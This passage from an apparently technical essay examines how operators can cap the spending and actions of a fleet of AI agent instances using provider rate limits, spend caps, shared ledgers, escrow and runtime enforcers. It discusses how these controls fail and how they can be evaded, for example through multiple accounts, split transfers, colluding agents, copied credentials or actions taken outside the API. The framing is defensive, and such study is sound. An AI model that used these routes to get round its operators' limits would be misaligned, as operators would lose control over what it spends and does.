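A concurrency cap limits how many requests are in progress at once, but not how many are made in total. Under a cap of 10, a fleet can complete 100 requests a minute if each takes six seconds, but only 10 if each takes a minute.

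Rule (a) is a concurrency cap of two. The service that issues the deployment credential could hand out two permits and make a third instance wait. An instance that crashes would never return its permit, so each permit needs an expiry time. The service must also disable the credential when the permit expires. Otherwise a slow instance could still use the credential after the service has given the permit to another instance.

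### What the providers count and promise

The table compares Anthropic's limits with those that OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, described in late 2026. Amazon Bedrock runs AI models for AWS customers, and AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* lists Bedrock's main quotas. API Gateway is a separate AWS product that lets customers limit requests to their own APIs.

| Limit | What it counts | Who shares it |
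|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, rate limits | requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute | an organisation, with optional lower limits for its workspaces |
| Anthropic, spend cap | dollars per calendar month | an organisation |
| Anthropic, batch limit | requests in the processing queue | an organisation |
| OpenAI, rate limits | mainly requests and tokens, per minute or per day | an organisation or one of its projects |
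| OpenAI, spend limit | dollars per month | an organisation or one of its projects |
| Amazon Bedrock | tokens per minute and per day, and for some models requests per minute | an account, separately for each model and geographical Region |
| API Gateway | requests per second or per chosen period | an account in one Region, an API or a single key |

AWS is the most direct about how accurate its limits are. *Throttle requests to your REST APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* describes them as "targets rather than guaranteed request ceilings". *Usage plans and API keys for REST APIs in API Gateway* advises customers not to rely on per-key quotas to control costs or block access.

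According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a customer can choose between an alert, which only sends a notification, and a hard limit, which makes further requests fail. After a fleet reaches its hard limit, that information takes time to spread through OpenAI's systems, so recorded spending can slightly exceed the limit.

Anthropic comes closest to an exact ceiling, since it describes the monthly cap as the maximum an organisation can spend. A customer can also set a lower limit on its default workspace, but that limit may not count or stop some usage, including sessions of Anthropic's Managed Agents service, though the organisation's limit still covers those sessions. An operator who must never spend more than 10 units should therefore set a provider's limit somewhat below 10.

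Counting tokens exactly is difficult partly because nobody knows in advance how long a model's answer will be. OpenAI uses the larger of the maximum length the customer allows and an estimate based on the length of the request. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them. Bedrock reserves tokens at the start of a request and adjusts the count at the end.

AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* gives an example in which Bedrock reserves too little quota for a request. The request has 4,000 countable input tokens and a maximum answer length of 1,250, so Bedrock reserves 5,250. The answer is 1,000 tokens long, but each output token counts five times towards the final deduction, which is 9,000. (AWS describes the reservation as slightly higher than the final deduction, which its own arithmetic contradicts.) If ten such requests arrived together under a quota of 52,500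 tokens, Bedrock could admit them all and end up deducting 90,000. It adjusts the count while the model is working, but it has already admitted the requests by then.

Token limits are also a poor substitute for spending limits. Anthropic's rate limits for most models don't count input tokens read from a cache, but customers still pay for those tokens at a reduced price. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens per minute who reads 80 percent of its input from a cache can process 10 million per minute.

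A single account's use may be counted against many separate quotas. A fleet that uses three Bedrock models in two Regions draws on at least six token quotas, so its combined use can be several times what any one quota allows. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* says that Bedrock's second access point has its own quotas and may apply further limits that customers can't see. Anthropic applies one limit to the combined traffic of several older Opus models but gives Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 separate limits. An operator who wants one total across all models has to look at spending.

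Even a daily quota may not restrict a fleet any more than a per-minute quota does. By default, Bedrock's daily quota for a model is its per-minute quota multiplied by the 1,440 minutes in a day, so a fleet that stays within the per-minute quota can't exceed the daily one.

OpenAI and Anthropic also limit how quickly usage may grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. A fleet can still grow fivefold in an hour at that pace, so such a limit gives the operator time to notice a runaway fleet but won't stop it.

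### Local and shared counters

A large service receives requests at many servers, called gateways, each of which must immediately admit or reject them. If every gateway keeps its own counter, the decision is fast, but no gateway has the total. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) describes a provider with ten sites that wants to limit one customer to 100 megabits per second (Mbps). If each site allows 100 Mbps, the customer can use 1,000. If each allows 10, the total stays within the limit, but a customer whose traffic all arrives at one site gets only a tenth of the bandwidth it paid for.

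A shared counter solves both problems. Every gateway queries one server before it admits a request, and the server checks and increases the count in one indivisible step, so two gateways can't both use the last of the quota. The counter is exact as long as the amount of quota each request will use is known in advance.

Asking another server takes time, but a 40-millisecond delay that would be serious for a network packet is hardly noticeable in a language model call that takes several seconds. The more serious drawback for a fleet of AI instances is that every request depends on one service, which may become overloaded or fail.

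Raghavan and colleagues designed a compromise in which the gateways exchange estimates:

1. Each gateway measures its own demand over a short interval and smooths out brief fluctuations.
2. It sends the result to a few other gateways, chosen at random, which pass the information on in later rounds.
3. Each gateway uses these messages to estimate the demand on the whole system and adjusts what it admits.

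They tried several rules for the third step. The most obvious one gives every gateway a copy of one global token bucket and subtracts the traffic that the other gateways report. This works badly when reports are late, because each gateway keeps subtracting traffic at an outdated rate.

The second rule, global random drop, discards each packet with probability $(D-L)/D$, where $D$ is the estimated total demand and $L$ the limit. If demand is 125 Mbps and the limit is 100 Mbps, each gateway drops 20 percent of its packets, and about 100 Mbps gets through. The third, flow proportional share, divides the limit among gateways according to how many active connections each serves. If one gateway has seven connections and another has three, a limit of 10 Mbps would ideally be split into 7 Mbps for the first and 3 Mbps for the second.

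Flow proportional share kept traffic close to a 50 Mbps limit with up to 490 gateways. Each gateway used 23 kbps to communicate, so 490 of them used about 11 Mbps, more than a fifth of the traffic they were controlling. This overhead would matter less for language models, where one small message can account for a request that takes a lot of computation.

*Distributed Rate Limiter*, a replication by Torre, Chang and Wang, found random drop less accurate than the original experiment did. They set a combined limit of 10 Mbps on two gateways with a 40-millisecond round trip between them. Traffic under random drop first peaked near 20 Mbps, compared with roughly 13 in the original. It settled at about 10.4 Mbps, even after Torre and colleagues made the gateways drop packets earlier and more often than the published rule requires. They attribute the excess to late information about total demand.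 Flow proportional share did better, with 6.2 Mbps at one gateway and 3.6 at the other.

An excess of 4 percent may be acceptable for network traffic, but rule (b) limits a total. A limiter that looks only at current demand never makes up for past excess, so a fleet that runs 4 percent above its permitted rate all day ends the day 4 percent over budget. Network senders also slow down when packets are lost, whereas an agent's software may just retry. OpenAI counts failed requests towards its per-minute limit, so instances that keep retrying can use up the fleet's allowance without getting any work done.

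Delay also bounds how far gateways with local counters can overshoot. If a fleet sends 50 requests per second and a gateway's information can be two seconds old, about 100 extra requests may pass after the fleet reaches its limit. A user's reply to *How precise is API Gateway throttling*, a question on AWS's forum, attributes that product's inaccuracy to this kind of delay, saying that servers probably take a few seconds to share their counts and that the bucket can go below zero in the meantime. AWS's documentation confirms only that clients can exceed the limits. Gateways could use the threshold counting described earlier instead of constant updates.

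### Failing open and failing closed

When a gateway can't reach the shared counter, it must either admit requests without counting them centrally (failing open) or refuse them (failing closed). An operator has the same choice whenever a monitor returns "unknown" for a spending rule.

When the counter is unavailable, a fleet that fails open keeps working without the limit until the counter returns. Failing closed preserves the limit but stops every instance, perhaps halfway through a database migration that is dangerous to abandon. An attacker who can overload the counter can therefore lift the limit on a fleet that fails open, or halt one that fails closed.

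An operator can choose a different policy for each kind of action. For example, reading a public document could fail open while deploying software fails closed. The operator can also give each gateway a small allowance to use during outages. Suppose the fleet's limit is 1,000 requests, the counter stops admitting them at 950, and ten gateways may each admit five without the counter. The fleet then stays within the limit even if every gateway uses its full allowance, provided that each gateway reports how much it used before it gets a new one.

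### A quota as a monitor

A quota both monitors and enforces a rule. Like rule (b) on the joint log, "at most 60 requests in each calendar minute" is a safety property that a single counter can check. An ordinary monitor would return "violation" after the 61st request, but a quota refuses that request, so the violation doesn't occur.

An exact quota also avoids the problem of missing reports. The trilemma that Kekatos and colleagues proved depends on events that happen without reaching the monitor. An instance can't get an answer from a provider's model unless the provider receives its request, so a counter that every request must pass through can't miss one. When the network fails, the instance has to wait and uses no quota in the meantime. The fleet therefore gives up some availability to keep its verdicts definite.

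*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a failure that this simple control could have prevented. In late 2025, a team deployed four research agents, and two of them got stuck asking each other for clarification. They ran for eleven days and produced a bill of $47,000. The team had set no budget limit and had no live cost monitoring.

That averages about $3 a minute over eleven days. A per-minute rate limit set high enough for normal work might never have stopped the agents, but a monthly cap of $1,000 would have stopped them in under six hours at that rate. But the cap has to suit the fleet. Anthropic's cap for its Scale tier is $200,000 a month, so the loop could have run its full eleven days if that were the only limit.

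Ye and Tan also compared eight widely used frameworks for building agents. All eight let developers limit the number of iterations and the running time, and four have complete built-in rate limiting. They report that none has cost budgets of the kind they propose. Since they made the comparison to motivate their own framework, developers should check each framework's current features before relying on the comparison.

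Caps have drawbacks even when they work. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, call usage limits a "quick but naïve fix" because an instance that reaches its limit halfway through a task wastes the tokens it has already used. An operator can reduce this waste by setting an alert below the hard limit, which gives instances time to finish or save their work.

Quotas suit rule (a), which limits the number of holders, and rule (b), which limits a sum. Like threshold counting, they can't enforce rule (c) or (d), which require matching particular events with each other.

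### One unit for unequal actions

A quota counts two actions equally if they use the same number of units, even if only one is harmful. For example, a model may need 200 tokens to summarise a memo and 200 to write a command that deletes a customer database, so a token limit that allows a thousand of these summaries also allows a thousand of these commands.

Providers do weight usage, but not by the consequences of each action. Bedrock counts an output token of some Claude models as 5, 10 or 15 tokens, depending on the model, and applies the same multiplier to a summary as to a deletion. An operator can set separate limits for each type of action, such as 1,000 document reads and two database deletions a day. Weighting each action by its likely consequences would be more flexible, but someone would have to estimate those consequences.

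### Several accounts

A provider applies quotas and rate limits to each account, and a fleet may use more than one account. If a fleet has $n$ accounts with a limit of $L$ each, it can use up to $nL$ in total while every account complies. This can happen without deception, for example when two departments of a company open separate accounts or when one fleet uses models from two providers.

Some users deliberately exploit separate counters. Raghavan and colleagues mention CoDeeN, a network of servers that delivered copies of web content. Its operators had to improvise a way to limit abusive users across its proxies, the servers that relay requests. Separate allowances add up across servers just as they do across accounts, and the remedy was likewise to count each user's traffic across all of them.

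The most direct way to limit combined use is to set the limit above the level of individual users or keys. OpenAI applies its rate limits to organisations and projects, not to individual users, so a customer doesn't gain capacity by adding users. Anthropic's limit for an organisation applies even if the limits of its workspaces add up to more. API Gateway's usage plans instead give each key its own quota, and only the limits on the whole API or account cover all keys together.

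Per-organisation limits do not cap the total usage of a customer who opens several organisations. Anthropic may start new organisations on lower limits, partly to prevent fraud, and raise those limits as the organisations build up a usage history. Twenty new organisations would then have much less capacity than twenty established ones. A provider can also check who controls each organisation and add up usage across those that belong to the same customer.

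Identity checks require customers to hand over personal or business records, and false documents can defeat them. A provider may also group accounts wrongly. If it treats all of a reseller's clients as one customer, for example, a busy client can use up the allowance of an unrelated one. Even perfect checks at one provider don't show what the same fleet does at another unless the two share their usage counts.

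The opposite problem arises when several fleets share one account. If one fleet uses up the organisation's limit, the others have to stop even though they have broken no rule. Limits on workspaces or projects reduce this risk. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens per minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for its other workspaces.

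### Actions outside the API

A model provider's quota counts requests to the model, not what an instance does with the answers. An instance can use a single request to write a program that makes a thousand purchases. The quota records one request, and the program keeps running even if the provider refuses the next request. The guard in *Global Coherence* failed for the same reason, because it counted ledger entries while the agents ran shell commands.

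The operator needs a quota at the payment service to limit purchases and one at the software release system to limit deployments. Each service can count its own actions exactly, but rule (b) may cover several kinds of spending. If the fleet is allowed to spend a combined 10 units on models and cloud servers, separate caps of 10 would let it spend 20, while caps of 5 may stop it from spending 8 on one and nothing on the other.

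When models run on private hardware, no provider counts their requests. The owner can install a gateway in front of them and apply any of the four methods above. This works well against accidents and runaway loops, but it gives no assurance to anyone else, since the owner can change the limit or remove the gateway. Outside services can still apply their quotas to these instances, but no outside party counts work that stays entirely on the owner's machines.

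## Shared budget ledgers, and the controls compared

Unlike separate quotas, a shared ledger can hold a fleet to 10 units across a model provider and a cloud company, because every service has to charge the same balance before it acts. A monitor that reads completed charges can detect that the total has passed 10, but only after the fleet has spent the money.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed budget overruns by AI agents from public bug reports. The overruns recur across 21 agent frameworks, but the collection doesn't show how common they are, because Khan searched for reports of them. According to Khan, the usual remedies, such as budget alerts and software that raises an error past a spending threshold, take effect only after a call has committed the fleet to paying. Suppose 30 calls costing 0.1 units each are in progress when spending reaches a threshold of 10 units.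 An alert can stop new calls, but those 30 still finish and bring the total to 13.

### Correcting a run before it breaks a rule

An enforcer is a monitor that can also replace a system's output before it takes effect. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) requires an enforcer to be sound and transparent. It is sound if the resulting traces satisfy the rule whatever inputs arrive, and transparent if it leaves outputs alone as long as it could still guarantee the rule later.

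An enforcer may have to act before any violation. Suppose a customer must eventually confirm every deployment. A deployment doesn't break this rule, because the confirmation may still come, so a monitor would return "unknown". But a sound enforcer has to block the deployment, because the customer may never confirm and the enforcer can't do it for them. Coenen and colleagues call the resulting record *losing*, because no choice of future outputs can guarantee the rule against every possible future input.

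For a fixed number $n$ of parallel traces and a rule with $k$ "for all" quantifiers, Coenen and colleagues build an enforcer in four steps:

1. Write the rule out for every choice of $k$ traces, which gives one LTL formula with $n^k$ parts.
2. Turn the formula into a game on a graph, in which the enforcer picks outputs and an opponent picks inputs.
3. Find all positions from which the enforcer can win, whatever the opponent does.
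4. While the system runs, track its position in the graph. If its next outputs would leave the winning positions, replace them and keep control from then on.

Coenen and colleagues give the construction's complexity as triple exponential in the number of traces, $n$. This overestimates the growth for a rule with a fixed number of quantifiers, $k$, because $n^k$ is then polynomial in $n$, but the construction is still doubly exponential in $n^k$. All of this computation happens before the system starts.

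In their prototype, preparation soon becomes impractical as the number of traces grows. For a fairness rule on a program that shares a resource between two processes, it took 313 seconds for two traces and didn't finish within two hours for more. Observational determinism, the model for rule (d), was easier. With one input bit and one output bit, preparation took half a second for three traces and 66 seconds for eight. The enforcer then processed eight traces of 10,000 steps in about half a second. The general method therefore runs quickly once prepared, but preparation would take far too long for a fleet of thousands.

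If traces arrive one after another without limit, no program can decide for every "for all" formula whether a sound and transparent enforcer exists. Coenen and colleagues guarantee only that the enforcer completes the current run correctly, so the next run may have no solution. For safety formulas, the enforcer can reuse much of the previous run's game. Their approach excludes rules that require some trace to exist, such as rule (c) as written for separate traces.

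Individual rules can still have simple enforcers. A fleet that makes no further charges can't break rule (b), so refusing charges always works as a last resort. The enforcer only has to compare each new total with 10. This assumes it can refuse every charge. If a supplier can add a late fee of up to 0.5 units, the fee is an input that the enforcer doesn't control, so it has to stop the fleet at 9.5.

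Rule (d) also has a simple enforcer, which stores the first output for each sequence of authorised inputs and returns it to any later instance that reaches that sequence. This makes the answers consistent, but if the first instance wrongly refused a refund, every later customer with the same request gets the same refusal. And if a confidential file influenced the first answer, the repeated answers reveal as much about the file as the first did.

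Stopping the instance isn't a safe alternative for secrecy rules because an attacker may learn something from the stop itself, as Coenen and colleagues note. *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) mentions a better option called secure multi-execution, which runs a program several times at different security levels. The copy that produces the public output never receives the confidential file.

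### Reserve, confirm and cancel

In an earlier example, two instances each checked that 6 units was within the limit of 10, and both spent 6. A shared counter doesn't prevent this if instances read it first and update it only after paying. Khan tested this pattern with an agent that hands work to several others at once. With a counter that was checked first and updated later, spending exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Three more careful designs never exceeded the cap in 30 runs each. One of them was an ordinary counter with a lock that lets only one agent at a time check and update it.

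A ledger avoids the problem by charging in two stages. Before an instance acts, it *reserves* the most budget the action could use. The ledger grants the reservation only if past spending, existing reservations and the new amount together stay within the limit, and it checks and updates the balance in one indivisible step. After the action, the ledger *confirms* the amount actually used and releases the rest. If the action definitely didn't happen, the ledger *cancels* the reservation.

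| Step | Reserved | Spent | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day begins | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Instance 1 reserves 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Instance 2 requests 6 and the ledger refuses | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Instance 1 pays 4 and the ledger confirms it | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Instance 2 requests 6 again and gets it | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Instance 2 drops its purchase before paying | 0 | 4 | 6 |

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs AI agents, also includes a preliminary check that reserves no quota. The check can reject a request that is obviously too large, but two instances can both pass it and together exceed the limit, so only the reservation enforces the limit.

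Reservations must be high enough to cover the actual cost, which makes them wasteful when costs are hard to predict. Khan's default method estimated a model call's cost from the length of its text and added a safety margin. It reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. If calls that cost 1 unit each reserve 5, a fleet with a limit of 10 can run only two at once. Counting the tokens exactly cut reservations to roughly the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. Neither method works for models that bill for hidden reasoning beyond the answer length the customer allows. Khan recommends relying first on the provider's own controls for these models.

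### Payments with an unknown outcome

Cancelling a reservation is safe only if the payment can no longer go through. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how a timeout can break the limit. Suppose a fleet may make two payments, and instances A and B have one each:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
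3. The coordinator stops waiting, assumes that A has crashed and returns A's payment to the balance.
4. B reserves the returned payment and pays again.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The fleet has now made three payments on a budget of two. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because the lack of a reply could mean either that the payment service never received A's request or that its reply is late.

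In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the amount stays charged until the payment service provides signed evidence, which can be a receipt or proof that the service never accepted the payment and never will. If neither arrives, the amount stays on hold until an administrator writes it off as spent. *Agent libOS* also charges the maximum when an outcome is unclear. These charges reduce the budget left for other actions. Ten uncertain payments of 1 unit each would use up the whole budget in rule (b), even if none went through.

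Zhu and Wang prove that confirmed spending plus the maximum cost of all uncertain payments never exceeds the budget. The proof depends on how the payment service behaves. Among other things, the service must:

- execute each numbered payment at most once
- never charge more than the reserved amount
- reject new requests from an instance whose budget the ledger has reassigned
- be the instances' only way to pay.

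An instance that has a company credit card number can spend money outside the ledger, so the fleet can overspend even when the ledger balances. Zhu and Wang tested the protocol by exhaustively checking small models and by crashing a two-process prototype at chosen moments. They did not test it on a live fleet.

### Splitting the budget in advance

If the ledger runs on one server, nobody can spend while that server is unreachable. Escrow reduces this dependence by dividing the budget into shares that different sites can spend on their own. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) gives the example of a health budget split between pharmacies and hospitals. A hospital can spend from its own share without contacting anyone, and a pharmacy can donate part of its share to another. The sites need to coordinate only when a local share is too small.

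*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) describes a counter that works this way. If the counter stands at 40 and must not fall below 10, the database can distribute 30 rights to subtract 1. A site without enough rights can't subtract, even if its information about the other sites is out of date.

For rule (b), five sites could receive 2 units each. Suppose four of them have each spent 1.5 units, and the fifth has spent nothing but needs 2.5 for a purchase. The fleet has 4 units left, so one of the four can transfer its last 0.5 to the fifth. If the network is down, the fifth site has to wait, even though the fleet has enough units for the purchase.

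When a site transfers part of its budget in Zhu and Wang's protocol, it first removes the amount from its own share. Neither site can spend that amount until the receiver accepts it or both sites agree that the receiver never will. If the message gets lost, the amount may stay in transit indefinitely, but it can't end up in both sites' shares.

No protocol can remove this loss of availability completely. Suppose one unit remains that belongs to neither of two sites, and the network splits. If only the first site receives a request, a protocol that stays available during the split must let it spend the unit. The same is true of the second site if only it receives a request. If both receive requests, each site has the same information as in the earlier cases, so both spend the same unit. Zhu and Wang prove that choosing at random doesn't help, because random choices that approve each request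 separately can also occur together. Escrow prevents this double spending by giving the unit to one site before the split.

Escrow gives each site a share, as does the threshold counting described earlier. A site that uses up its share must stop spending under escrow, whereas under threshold counting it sends a signal and keeps spending.

### A simulated fleet of purchasing agents

A fleet can't fully undo some of its actions. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler use a ledger to limit the lasting losses from such actions. They simulate 50 purchasing agents, each with a limit of $50,000 per purchase and a limit on how often it may buy. The company tolerates a total lasting loss of $250,000. A typical purchase costs about $15,000, and the company can recover 75 percent of that on average.

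Each run lasts 1,000 time steps. For 50 of them, a price alert makes every agent 100 times more likely to propose a purchase. With these settings, the agents make about 24 proposals in the calm period and 125 in the burst. The amount the company will recover isn't known in advance, so the ledger charges 52 percent of the price, which covers the loss for 95 percent of purchases.

With only per-agent limits, the fleet exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, and losses averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. With the ledger, the fleet never exceeded it. Losses averaged 0.48 times the tolerance because the ledger charged 52 percent of the price, while the company lost only 25 percent on average.

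The overrun grew with the fleet. Ten agents stayed within the tolerance, but 200 lost 9.7 times the permitted amount and 1,000 lost 48 times. These figures follow almost directly from the set-up, because the tolerance stayed at $250,000 and 20 times as many agents lose about 20 times as much. Still, they show what happens when a company adds agents but keeps the limit on each one unchanged. With the ledger, losses stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance at every fleet size.

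Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested a circuit breaker, which stops the fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance. When the breaker received losses instantly, the final loss was 1.03 times the tolerance. With a 50-step delay, it was 2.2 times the tolerance, nearly as high as with no breaker. The burst lasts 50 steps, so most of the losses had already occurred by the time the breaker reacted.

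The ledger allowed all routine purchases before the burst, but only 14 percent of the traffic during it. After the burst, purchases largely had to wait until the budget was renewed. Some of this blocking is intended, since allowing the whole burst would break the tolerance. But actual losses used less than half of the tolerance, so a ledger with better estimates could have allowed more. Doubling the budget would also allow more purchases, but it led to overruns in up to a third of runs. Letting a human approve up to 50 further actions per period restored post-burst purchasing to 93 percent and added $75,000 of approved exposure. The study doesn't count approved losses as overruns.

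Splitting the budget equally wouldn't work well here. Each of the 50 agents would get $5,000, but the ledger charges $7,800 for a typical $15,000 purchase, so most agents couldn't make even one.

The ledger also failed when its charges were wrong:

| Problem | Runs that exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| The ledger charges half of the correct amount | 32% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers count as refundable | 77% |
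| A shared shock cuts average recovery from 75 to 25 percent | 59% |

Half of the correct charge is 26 percent of the price, barely above the average loss of 25 percent, so the ledger has almost no safety margin and an unlucky run exceeds the tolerance. In the third case, the company loses 75 percent of the price on average during the burst, while the ledger still charges 52 percent. Raising the charges during the burst helps only if the ledger detects the shock almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, 39 percent of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a delay of ten steps was no better than no detection.

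Agents could also try to evade limits by splitting one transfer into many small ones. The limits on individual agents let a full $1.5 million through this way. The ledger allowed $459,000 because its charge depends on the amount at risk, not the number of transfers.

All of these results come from a simulation whose prices and recovery rates Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose. To test whether shared triggers make agents act alike, they examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In one benchmark, agents that encountered the same planted instruction took the same external action in an average of 84 percent of runs. This supports the assumption that losses can occur together, but not the particular loss rates in the simulation.

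In a test on one machine, the ledger took a median of 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm a charge. That version kept everything in memory and could not recover from a crash. A ledger in real use would have to write each charge to disk and, if it ran across several machines, sometimes wait for them to agree.

For rule (b), the pricing problem mostly disappears if the limit is on money paid, since the payment service has the exact price, but it remains if an operator tries to limit harm.

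### The three controls on the four rules

The table compares a formal monitor, a quota and a ledger. A "monitor" here is a program that reads the joint log and returns a verdict but cannot block anything.

| Rule | Control | Can it express the rule? | When does it act? | What must it observe? | How does it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) credential | Monitor | Yes | After a third instance takes the credential | Who takes and returns it, in order | Lost or misordered events |
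| | Quota | Yes, as a cap of two permits | Before | Requests and returns at the issuer | Copied credentials, or permits that expire while the credential still works |
| | Ledger | Yes, with two credits | Before | The same as the quota | Copied credentials, or a lost return that blocks a credit |
| (b) spending | Monitor | Yes | After the charge that exceeds 10 | Every charge and its amount | Missing charges hide an overspend |
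| | Quota | Only for one service and the unit it counts | Before, sometimes with an overshoot | Requests to that service | Other accounts and services |
| | Ledger | Yes | Before | Maximum cost before payment, actual cost after | Payments outside the ledger, low estimates, refunds after a timeout |
| (c) approval | Monitor | Yes, on the joint log | After the deployment | Approver, deployer, deployment number and order | A late approval record causes a false alarm |
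| | Quota | No | – | – | Can't match approvals with deployments |
| | Ledger | Yes, with one-use permits | Before | Approver, deployer and deployment number | False identities or careless approvals |
| (d) same output | Monitor | Yes, for recorded runs | After a different answer | Authorised inputs and outputs | No comparable run, or a poor definition of "same" |
| | Quota | No | – | – | Counts requests without comparing answers |
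| | Ledger | No | – | – | Adds up charges without comparing answers |

For rule (a), the quota and the ledger are nearly the same control, since both hand out two permits. They differ when an instance crashes without returning its permit. A quota lets the permit expire after a set time. A ledger that follows Zhu and Wang's rule for payments would keep counting the permit as used until there is proof that the instance can no longer use the credential. Disabling the credential provides that proof, but nobody can recall a payment that may already be on its way. Neither control helps if an instance gives copies of the credential to others, because the issuer still counts one holder.

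For rule (b), a lost report makes the monitor's total too low, whereas a lost confirmation leaves the reservation in place and can make the ledger's total too high. Like an exact quota, the ledger avoids the trilemma that Kekatos and colleagues proved for monitors, because it records a charge before the payment can happen, but it may stop a fleet that still has money left.

Apart from the small overshoots described in the previous section, a quota works for rule (b) if the whole budget goes to one provider and that provider caps spending.

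A balance alone can't enforce rule (c). If a ledger only added 1 for each approval and subtracted 1 for each deployment, instance 5 could use an approval that instance 8 gave to instance 3, or approve its own deployment. The ledger therefore has to issue single-use permits that each name one deployment, and it has to reject a permit if the approver and the deployer are the same instance. This makes it an access control system as much as a ledger. It can't verify that the approver examined the software, but the rule doesn't require that.

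The monitor's entry for rule (c) assumes a complete joint log because, by Stucki and colleagues' theorem, monitoring separate traces cannot produce a verdict on the co-signature version.

Only the monitor can check rule (d), but it finds two different answers to the same request only after the fleet has given both, and it can't determine which was right. The enforcer that repeats the first answer acts before a different answer goes out, but it has to store every authorised input and output and sit between the instances and their users. Neither can prove that a confidential file had no influence on an answer.

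### Combining controls

An operator who wants to enforce all four rules needs more than one control. The operator could reasonably put a ledger in front of payments, have the credential's issuer limit its holders, require one-use approvals at the release system, and compare runs overnight for rule (d). The first three controls must respond before an action goes ahead, so they should store only balances and permits. The comparison for rule (d) can take hours without delaying anyone, and it can use a separate log with tighter access.

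The overnight comparison also costs money if it repeats requests with the confidential details replaced. These repeat runs should have their own share of the budget, perhaps 1 of the 10 units, so that a busy day doesn't leave the audit without funds.

The ledger can violate rule (d) by enforcing rule (b). Suppose instance 1 grants a refund at noon, and instance 2 refuses the same request at 5 p.m. because the ledger has no money left. The operator could count "money is available" as part of the authorised input, so that the two requests no longer match. But a customer who is refused can then infer that the fleet has run out of money, which the company may prefer to keep private.

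Permits can also block each other. An instance that takes the deployment credential and then waits an hour for approval occupies one of the two places the whole time. If two instances do this and the only available approver needs the credential to inspect the software, none of them can continue. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's ledger checks the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the company together, and reserves from all of them or none. A release system could treat the credential, the approval and the money the same way, so that an instance never holds one while it waits for another.

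A monitor is still useful with a ledger in place because it can check the ledger's assumptions. Suppose the ledger has confirmed 8.2 units of model use, but the provider's bill shows 9.6. Either the missing 1.4 units went through another account, or the provider reported too little use at the time. Khan points out that a client's budget control limits only the cost that the provider reports during operation, so an operator has to compare that reported cost with the bill. This comparison comes too late to prevent the overspend, but it can reveal a payment route that the ledger doesn't cover.

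A provider's hard spending limit can back up the ledger. If the ledger's limit is 10 units and the provider's is 11, the provider's limit has no effect while the ledger works. If a software error makes the ledger approve everything, model spending stops at about 11. Cloud servers and other purchases would need their own limits. These limits can add up to more than the fleet's budget because they only have to restrict overspending until somebody repairs the ledger.
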